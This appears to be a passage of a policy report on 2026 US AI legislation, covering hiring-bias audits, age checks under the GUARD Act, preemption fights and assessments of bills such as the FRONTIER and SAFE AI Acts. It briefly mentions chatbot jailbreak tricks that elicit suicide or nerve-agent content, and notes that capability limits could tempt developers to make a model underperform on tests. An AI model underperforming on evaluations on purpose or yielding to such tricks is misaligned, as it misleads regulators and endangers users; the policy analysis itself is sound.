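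Private suits matter more now because the federal government is abandoning disparate impact cases. Under this legal theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes a protected group without a good business reason. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the theory in April 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department called the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional (Appel, 2026, *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991, so applicants can still bring these suits over race and sex whatever the agencies do.

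In December 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that made companies report their workers' race and sex, according to Hsu (2026), *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*. New York's audit rules take their racial categories from the federal form used for those reports. A city or state that wants its audit law to last should write its own categories and ratio into the law instead of referring to federal ones.

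### The case against these laws

Businesses complain about cost and uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost and that companies will see the final text only shortly before it applies. He asks for at least twelve months to prepare. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but as Crenshaw notes, that promise isn't binding. These are fair criticisms. His request for a narrower presumption about when a tool "materially influences" a decision is less attractive, because it could recreate New York's loophole.

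Audits cost small employers more per applicant. If an audit costs $40,000, an employer with 200 applicants pays $200 per applicant, and one with 400,000 pays ten cents. Small employers can share a vendor's audit, as New York allows, but pooled results provide little information about any one employer's cutoff. A drafter could have the vendor pay for the full audit and ask small employers to report only their cutoffs and selection rates.

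Critics of disparate impact argue that, in the example with groups A and B, an employer under pressure to reach 0.8 might pass people because of their race, which is itself illegal. This risk is real if a statute makes 0.8 a legal minimum, but much smaller if a low ratio only requires the employer to show that the tool predicts job performance and that no equally good tool produces a smaller disparity.

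Audit laws may also push employers back to human screening, which no one audits. This would hurt applicants if recruiters are more biased than the software they replace. New York could reduce this incentive by asking large employers for selection rates regardless of how they screen applicants.

The strength of the free-speech objection depends on what the law regulates. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still be a regulation of conduct, not speech. Rejecting someone based on a score should also count as conduct. A duty to publish selection rates is somewhat riskier because it compels speech, although courts accept compelled statements of fact more readily than compelled statements of opinion. A law that told a chatbot's developer how to write about race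 or religion would probably fail a free-speech challenge.

### Protected groups or political viewpoints

People who agree that AI should be "unbiased" may mean opposite things. Civil rights groups mean that a system shouldn't disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. Many conservatives mean that a chatbot shouldn't favor the left, and some see laws against algorithmic discrimination as a source of that bias. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. An executive order in December 2025 had warned that the ban might force models to give false results.

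That warning would be correct for groups A and B if the base rates were accurate and the law required a ratio of 0.8. Colorado's act required reasonable care rather than a particular ratio. If the base rates reflected managers' bias, correcting for it would make the tool more accurate.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill includes audits for political bias, so the term "bias audit" could attract votes from both sides without making clear what they are voting for. Audits for discrimination and for political bias need different evidence. An auditor can count how many women a tool rejects, but to grade a chatbot's answer on abortion, someone has to define the neutral answer, and a government that does so invites a First Amendment challenge. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by covering decisions about people and excluding opinions. An auditor could then submit résumés that differ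 only in whether they mention the College Republicans or the College Democrats, just as she would vary the applicant's name. Federal employment law doesn't protect political affiliation in private jobs, so legislators would have to add that protection explicitly.

### One audit profession for two kinds of audit

Supporters of both agendas want outsiders to check companies' claims, so auditing could be a fifth shared instrument, though the audits they want have little in common.

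| | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Safety audit of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Past scores and decisions, often without the model | The model with safeguards off, internal records, staff |
| Data | Applicants' race, sex and age | Dangerous test tasks, logs of agents' actions, incident reports |
| Tests | Comparing rates between groups | Eliciting dangerous abilities, defeating safeguards |
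| One bad result | Means little without a pattern | May be enough to stop a release |
| Independence | Employer or vendor usually pays; 11 auditors found in New York | Few qualified testers, who often depend on the developer for access |
| Publication | Summary for the public | Some findings too dangerous to publish |

A biologist who can judge whether a model helps with a pathogen has no particular skill at measuring a hiring tool's effect on older women, so a single certificate covering both would be worthless. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, found that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Safety auditors face the same three decisions, and a profession could write common rules for these decisions.

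Accountants already follow the same professional rules whether they audit a bank or a hospital, though each kind of audit requires special knowledge. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts this approach to AI, with auditors checking a system against criteria fixed in advance. It treats a company's governance and its own risk assessment as prerequisites for a sufficiently rigorous bias test. Auditing these prerequisites would be much the same at the hypothetical hiring vendor and the frontier developer. At both companies, an auditor has to confirm that the tested version is the one in use, that nobody has removed unfavorable records from the logs, and that someone with authority reads the risk assessment.

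The rules on auditor independence could be the same for discrimination as for catastrophic risk. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and created a board to inspect the firms. AI auditors are also tempted to please the companies that pay them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one firm stated in its audits whether a tool had "passed", and they found none in which it had failed. As with private verifiers under a licensing law, the regulator should assign the auditors and collect their fees.

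Inspection doesn't require many staff. If 10 of an auditor's 40 reports are faulty, an inspector who repeats five of them at random has a 78% chance of picking at least one faulty report. New York's comptroller did something similar by reviewing the city's 32 cases again. The inspector needs the original evidence, so both kinds of auditor should have to keep it for several years. They should also file every report with the regulator, because employers in New York sometimes replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

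A shared auditing profession for safety and bias would be useful soon, since the companies in the White House accord are looking for outside auditors and employers in New York already need them. Frontier developers have far more money, so they could hire most of the competent auditors. A statute could require firms licensed for safety audits to take a share of bias audits at regulated fees, though a firm that resented the work might do it badly. Paying for bias audits from a levy on vendors would probably work better, because it would give auditors a reason to specialize in them.

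## Resolving conflicts and winning support for a joint bill

A levy could keep frontier developers from hiring every competent auditor, but money won't resolve every conflict in a joint bill. Protecting children from chatbots may require adults to prove their age. A regulator that assigns staff to test models for weapons risks has fewer left to answer consumers' complaints. To win votes, the bill's sponsors may also agree to override state laws that other people rely on.

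### Age checks and the GUARD Act

Under California's SB 243, a chatbot company can limit its duties by not asking how old its users are. The GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, would make companies ask. According to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30. The amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), bans AI companions for everyone under 18 and sets out this procedure:

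1. On the day the act takes effect, the company freezes every existing account.
2. To reopen an account, the user proves that they are an adult, for example with a government ID, or with age information that a bank, phone or app store has taken from one. Typing in a birth date is not enough.
3. The company shuts out anyone it identifies as a minor.
4. The company repeats the check periodically.

Each violation could cost up to $250,000. The bill doesn't give families a right to sue, and a state attorney general could only ask a court to stop the violation.

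Most of the people who would lose privacy to age checks are adults. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors among Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, so a company with similar users would have to check nine adults for every minor it tried to exclude. If the check wrongly rejected 2% of adults and missed 10% of minors, it would lock out about 380,000 adults and let in 210,000 minors. A woman may also avoid asking a chatbot about her abusive husband if the company knows her name.

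The bill limits the privacy risk of age checks by requiring companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it and never sell or share it. The ban on transfers matters when a company goes bankrupt, as Character Technologies did, but it covers only the age-check data and not the conversations. However, a company may keep the data for as long as it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance", and the threat of a $250,000 penalty gives it good reason to keep proof for years. The bill lets companies rely on an age signal from a phone or app store, but it should require them to offer that option. The chatbot company would then learn only that the user is an adult, and it could delete any other document right after the check.

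The bill's reach is also uncertain. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions of the bill. The original required age checks for every chatbot, while the amended version requires them only for AI companions. But a companion can be any chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and responds to "emotional disclosures from the user". A general chatbot that comforts a student whose grandmother has died might qualify. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots* reports critics' fears that children could lose homework help and access to customer service. The fear about customer service is weak because the bill exempts chatbots limited to a narrow purpose. The fear about homework is reasonable, and a drafter could address it by covering only products that their makers design or market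 for companionship, or that a large share of users treat as companions.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects that the ban leaves parents no say. Its *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that some companions help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. ITIF analyst Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. These would spare most adults an ID check, but companies would still need some idea of which users are children to apply safeguards meant for them. A complete ban would also keep teenagers from using harmless products. Licensing companions that pass a safety test would let teenagers use some of these, though the products that fail would still require age checks.

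Identity checks are much easier to justify for catastrophic risk. If a developer limits a model's most dangerous biological abilities to vetted laboratories, perhaps a few thousand professionals would have to identify themselves, and most already do so to order DNA.

### Dividing a regulator's staff

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 400 people. Suppose Congress also asked CAISI to handle consumer complaints about chatbots, deepfakes and hiring tools. If it received 100,000 complaints a year and spent four hours on each, the work would take 400,000 hours, or 250 people working 1,600 hours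 each. Only 150 people would be left to test models and supervise auditors. If complaints doubled after a scandal, handling them would take 500 people, 100 more than the budget would cover.

Complaints would tend to get priority, because the people who make them can call their representative, and nobody calls about a pathogen test that wasn't done. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the director might instead leave complaints unanswered. Either way, the people harmed by the decision have no say in it.

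Congress could prevent this by giving the two jobs separate budgets or separate agencies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), would use separate agencies. The Energy Department would evaluate advanced models, while companies would send their bias audits to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But a developer may then have to answer the same questions twice, and each agency may miss something the other knows. A trick that gets a chatbot to discuss suicide methods with a child may also get it to discuss nerve agents, so a statute should make the agencies share incident reports.

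Fees can make companies pay for the work they create. Frontier developers would pay for weapons tests, and companion-chatbot companies would pay for the staff who handle complaints about companions. Taxpayers would cover the rest, including complaints about companies that have disappeared.

### The Great American AI Act

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, creates a sharper conflict, because Congress can enact one agenda's rules in exchange for overriding the other's. Developers want a single national rulebook, but states have passed most American AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee tied the ban to federal money for broadband. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The White House kept asking for a national framework, most recently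 in recommendations to Congress in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The 2025 proposal offered almost nothing in return for the lost state laws. The Great American AI Act offered a real exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports its main terms:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire a federally licensed auditor, who would check on them twice a year.
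- They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use or deploy one.

Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of the state's watermarking law.

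In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks courts would go further. He works mainly on catastrophic risk and considers the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed for federal law. But the draft defines development to include choosing what to train a model for, fine-tuning it and testing it before release. He expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). There, federal law barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules, so California could not enforce its rules by banning sales of meat from slaughterhouses that broke them.

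On that reading, the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. State laws on children's chatbots might or might not survive. The hypothetical companion-chatbot company could comply with SB 243's three-hour reminders without changing its model, so that duty looks safe. But if the company had to retrain the model to stop the chatbot from telling children to engage in sexual conduct, its lawyers would argue that federal law had overridden the duty to prevent this. A family might spend a year in court over that question before the court considered what the chatbot had said.

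Supporters of frontier safety would have gained a lot from the exchange. Illinois already has a law requiring safety audits, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor, and Bullock notes that the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license. Yet Bullock opposed the draft as written, because it gave up child-safety laws without offering children anything and would block state laws that legislators might otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029. He also found the draft unclear about what would happen if a developer ignored its auditor.

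Timing was another problem. CAISI's powers would also have ended after three years. If CAISI needed 18 months to write its rules and license auditors, states would have given up three years of lawmaking for 18 months of audits. A bill that preempts state laws should count its time limits from the date the first audit is due.

Few organizations liked the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which works mainly on catastrophic risk, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that states had done far more for child safety and consumer protection. NetChoice, an industry group, supported the effort but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition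 from labor groups. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* quotes leading House Democrats who said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Steinhauser's objection is the most revealing, since his group could have accepted federal audits and left child-safety advocates to fight alone. Solidarity wasn't his only motive, because he would also have lost state laws that served his own agenda. But a coalition is easier to hold together when all its members would lose something from a bad trade.

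### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's sponsors introduced its frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after releasing the draft. They wanted a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

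This came close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which a federal law replaces only state laws that serve the same purpose. A critic of the June draft now praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Narrowing preemption therefore won support from advocates of both agendas without adding any rules for children.

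Trahan's revised version, under discussion by early December, gives up even that. Hashim and colleagues report that it leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may be why Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally signed on to the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

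| Proposal | For catastrophic risk | For near-term harms | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Compulsory federal evaluations | Duty of care, ban on companions for minors, bias audits | Varies by title; states may protect children more strictly |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audits, safety plans, incident reports | Penalties for some AI-assisted crimes; no child-safety rules | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
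| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, safety plans, incident reports | Outside its scope | One national standard on catastrophic-risk audits and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations, power to block dangerous models | Outside its scope | Stronger state laws survive |
| GUARD Act | Outside its scope | Age checks, ban on companions for minors | State laws at least as protective survive |

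If states keep their stronger laws, developers must pay to comply with several sets of rules. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. The cost is smaller for frontier safety, where New York copied California's thresholds and definitions. A sensible compromise would let a company file one federal safety plan that every state has to accept, while states remain free to ban particular harms and to let victims sue. Preempting state rules to win Republican votes is reasonable if the federal rule covers the same harm and is at least as strict, but it would be unreasonable to give up state rules on child abuse images in exchange for better audits of bioweapon risk.

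### Senator Blackburn's package

Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026, includes something that almost every group wants. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, it would create a duty of care for chatbots, make developers liable when their systems cause harm, and fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day if they refuse a federal evaluation. The draft would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks for every chatbot user, which goes further than the amended GUARD Act. It would also require yearly audits of high-risk systems for bias, including political bias.

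The draft sets a separate preemption rule for each title, an approach worth copying. Its title on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness would replace state rights to sue but keep state laws on sexually explicit or election-related copies. The titles on children let states set stricter rules. The law firm warns that a general clause protecting broadly applicable state laws may leave so many in force that companies would not get the single set of rules the draft is supposed to provide.

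The draft also repeals Section 230 after two years, declares that training AI on copyrighted work is not fair use, and makes data centers pay for power lines. These clauses bring new opponents. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Suppose 35 senators want both frontier audits and child-safety rules, 10 want only the audits, 30 only the child-safety rules, and 25 neither.

- The child-safety rules alone get 65 votes and pass.
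- The audits alone get 45 and fail.
- A joint bill starts with 45 votes and needs 15 of the 30 senators who want only the child-safety rules.
- If a clause on copyright drives away 10 of the first 45, the joint bill needs 25 of those 30.

In this example, bundling rescues the audits but gives children's advocates nothing they couldn't have won separately. They should agree to it only if Senate leaders will make time for just one AI bill, or if the joint bill contains stronger protections for children than a separate one could.

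Even popular child-safety bills can stall. The House overwhelmingly passed a package on children's online safety on June 29, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the chambers disagreed about whether social networks should owe children a duty of care. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, which included protections from chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Adding frontier audits to a child-safety bill would not settle the disagreement between the chambers.

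### Does talk of extinction distract from near-term harms?

Some people focused on near-term AI harms think any alliance with groups worried about extinction is a mistake. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned lawmakers that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract them from more immediate problems.

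The argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is strongest when applied to legislatures. Voters can worry about both pathogens and biased hiring, but a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. AI companies also have a reason to prefer that legislatures focus on catastrophe, since a law like SB 53 mostly makes them publish plans, while a law on chatbots or hiring could lose them customers this year. Talk of extinction could therefore harm today's victims even if the risk is real and everyone who raises it is sincere.

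In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news about AI affects the way the public rates its harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated different harms.

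Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

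In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study found no significant change. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination or misinformation. But they can't show what years of such headlines would do, and participants, unlike legislators, could rate every harm highly without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

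*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judged the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had held steady or grown alongside it. Congress's record in 2026 is mostly consistent with that finding, since concern about extinction did not crowd out other bills. The House passed its child-safety package in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills, including one requiring outside audits of advanced developers, had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for votes on three proposals, including a ban on superintelligence.

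Discrimination is a harder case, since Colorado and the federal government both retreated from addressing it while frontier safety gained attention. Business opposition and the Trump administration's hostility to disparate impact law explain that retreat better than the shift in attention does. But frontier safety's new supporters in Congress have done little to reverse it.

### The coalition and its minimum demands

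Arnold and Toner (2024), both at Georgetown University, argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the two camps' feud was helping technology lobbyists. They proposed five areas where the camps could work together: expertise in government, better methods for measuring AI systems, independent audits, disclosure (including a public incident-tracking system), and clear liability rules. They suggested that federal agencies start by buying certain AI systems only if an independent auditor has certified them.

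Liability is the only item on their list that is also one of the four shared instruments. The rest are mainly institutions and information that any AI law would need, which makes them easier to agree on. The difficult choices, about which harms the government measures first and whose incidents it investigates, come later. Their proposals for audits and disclosure remain relevant, since the frontier bills of 2026 rely heavily on both.

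The alliance they wanted appeared in the September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), which 20 organizations and five individuals signed. The letter asked Congress for standards and testing for advanced AI, and for a federal "floor" that lets states go further. Of these requests, the floor would do the most to address near-term harms, because it would protect state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring. Consumer and child-safety groups support standards for frontier models, and in return the groups worried about catastrophe help defend state laws, which is a reasonable exchange.

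The exchange is still uneven, because Congress could meet all of the letter's minimum demands without reducing near-term harms. The letter leaves rules on children and chatbots out of those demands, and it doesn't mention discrimination, deepfakes or elections. Neither the AI Now Institute nor the Distributed AI Research Institute signed it, though it's possible that nobody asked them to.

Child-safety groups could probably bargain for more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that frontier-safety groups need child-safety groups more than the reverse, although the test came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. Child-safety groups could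 support the bill only if its text includes one specific rule, such as a duty of care for companion chatbots.

The 2026 midterms provide some evidence that supporting AI rules is politically safe, but little that it wins elections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator. His win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still advance, though one race can't show that voters chose him for his bill. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's did poorly.

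Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which strengthens members who want to keep state laws. Democrats will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, so preemption will probably return to the negotiations. Child-safety and civil rights groups should decide before then which state laws they would give up and what they would want in return.

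## Judging a complete proposal: two worked assessments

Groups bargaining over a bill need to know what its text would do for each of them. They can find out by checking each clause against the five harms. In the tables below, a clause "reaches" a harm if it puts a duty on someone well placed to prevent that harm, or gives victims a remedy they could use. It reaches a harm "in part" if it covers only some cases or depends on rules not yet written, and otherwise it misses the harm.

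### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their outline for an AI law in September 2023. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reports that companies would need a license to work on language models like GPT-4, and for face recognition and other "high risk" uses. Applicants would have to test their models for potential harm before deployment and disclose what went wrong after launch. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the licensing requirement as registration with an independent oversight body. In this outline, registering a model is part of getting the license.

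| Clause | Deciding words | Discrimination | Election disinformation | Sexual deepfakes | Harm to children | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License and register | Sophisticated models, or those used in "high-risk situations" | In part | In part | In part | In part | Reaches |
| Liability | "Private rights of action" | Reaches | In part | In part | Reaches | In part |
| New bans | Explicit deepfakes, AI-made child abuse images, "election interference" | Misses | In part | Reaches | In part | Misses |
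| Transparency | Watermarks on deepfakes, notice to users, public database of incidents | In part | In part | Misses | In part | In part |
| Consumer and child protection | "Strict limits" on generative AI for children; human review of decisions | In part | Misses | Misses | Reaches | Misses |
| Export controls | Transfers to "adversary nations" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | In part |

The liability clause would do the most for near-term victims. It covers companies whose systems violate civil rights, so an applicant like Derek Mobley could probably have sued a hiring vendor without showing that the vendor acted as the employer's agent. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, according to a Cointelegraph item republished by Binance (2023). This would remove one of the main uncertainties in a family's case against a chatbot company. But the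 wording is too broad, because a small forum that uses AI to filter spam might lose its immunity for what its users post.

No clause fully covers election disinformation. A ban on "election interference" would need a definition narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge, and California's legislators failed to write one.

The framework scores well partly because it is only an outline, with no coverage thresholds, penalties or burdens of proof. "Strict limits" on AI for children could mean a reminder every three hours or a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18, and legislators who agree on the phrase may disagree about both measures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that licensing AI firms appropriately would first require definitions.

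### Licenses and lawsuits in the same bill

The licensing clause would make the liability clause more useful. If the hypothetical companion-chatbot company needed a license, the regulator's file would contain its test results and incident reports, and a failed test on self-harm would be strong evidence for a family suing the company. But the file would exist only if the regulator treated companionship as a high-risk use, and claimants would need access to it.

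Licensing can also take away a victim's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device barred his claims, because Congress had preempted state requirements that differed from the federal ones. AI companies would ask for the same protection in exchange for accepting a license. A joint bill should state that a license is some evidence of reasonable care but not a defense.

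Covering many uses would also leave the regulator less time for each application. Suppose it has 200 examiners who each work 1,600 hours a year, and each application takes 400 hours. It could decide 800 applications a year. That would easily cover twenty frontier developers, but if 3,000 vendors of hiring, lending and companion software also applied, deciding all the applications would take almost four years. The regulator would be tempted to accept the vendors' own tests, as the EU will for hiring tools.

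### What happened to the 2023 outline

The senators' subcommittee held a hearing on the framework within days, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. But AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* lists the framework as not enacted. When Hawley asked the Senate in December 2023 to pass a separate bill on AI and Section 230 by unanimous consent, Senator Ted Cruz objected. According to CSIS, the Trump administration later departed from President Biden's focus on governing AI risks and concentrated on winning a race with China, partly by removing regulations it considered burdensome.

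Much of the outline has since reappeared in separate bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act replaces the license with compulsory federal testing. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act covers product liability, and Hawley's GUARD Act strictly limits AI companions for children. None of these bills has become law. Congress did ban publishing sexual deepfakes through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had other sponsors.

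Most of the separate bills have stalled too, so combining everything may not be why the framework failed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had sympathetic victims and support from large technology companies, and it needed no new agency. Its success is better evidence for choosing a popular, cheap clause than for splitting up every package.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs's office had earlier promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the draft stronger than the MONITOR Act or the revised FRONTIER Act, and note that it is the only one of the three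 with sponsors from both parties.

In the table, the quoted words on growth come from the draft. The other quotations come from the draft's sponsors or from Hashim and colleagues' description of it.

| Clause | Deciding words | Discrimination | Election disinformation | Sexual deepfakes | Harm to children | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators, safety standards and power to block release | Tests before "internal or external deployment" | Misses | Misses | In part | In part | Reaches |
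| Limits on growth | "Bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reaches |
| Liability | "Unintended actions" against "third-parties" | Misses | Misses | In part | Misses | In part |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Duties on "frontier labs" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reaches |
| Emergency orders | "Serious and immediate danger" | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reaches |
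| No preemption of stronger state laws | "A floor – not a ceiling" | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |

Of the four hypothetical companies, the draft would probably cover only the frontier developer. A safety standard could plausibly include how that developer's own chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager or to a request for a fake nude image of a classmate, so two entries in the first row are marked "in part". The law would not cover the hiring vendor or the nudify app, whatever the standard contained.

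The draft would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, early enough to catch problems like the attack on Hugging Face. The 2023 framework required tests only before deployment. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to sympathize with its staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its inspectors is stationed at the same American reactor site, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, should rotate its evaluators too.

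The liability clause would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but after a large enough disaster the developer still couldn't pay the full damages. A child harmed by a chatbot is a user rather than a third party, and so probably has no claim. The parents might argue that they are third parties, but in many states a wrongful-death claim depends on whether the child could have sued.

For a sexual deepfake, the case could depend on what "unintended" means. The girl in the photograph is a third party, but the user intended the result. She could sue the developer of a model like Grok if the final text covers anything the developer did not intend, but not if it covers only actions that nobody requested.

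The draft meets the minimum demands in the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, but it does nothing about discrimination or election disinformation beyond leaving state laws alone.

### How a limit on growth might work

The draft would let CAISI require developers to set and "adhere to" limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

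Suppose CAISI measured capability by the length of software task a model can usually complete, and allowed that length to double at most once every six months. The frontier developer's current model can handle 16-hour tasks. Six months later, its successor can handle 64-hour tasks. That is two doublings, so the developer would have to hold the new model back for another six months.

CAISI could instead let training compute triple each year, so the developer could go from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 9 × 10²⁶. An inspector can check this from computing records. But if better methods also doubled the value of each operation, the new model would perform as though the developer had used six times as much compute. A capability limit avoids that problem but gives the developer a reason to make its model do badly on the test. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit, and it would need evaluators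 inside the company to enforce either one, because outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

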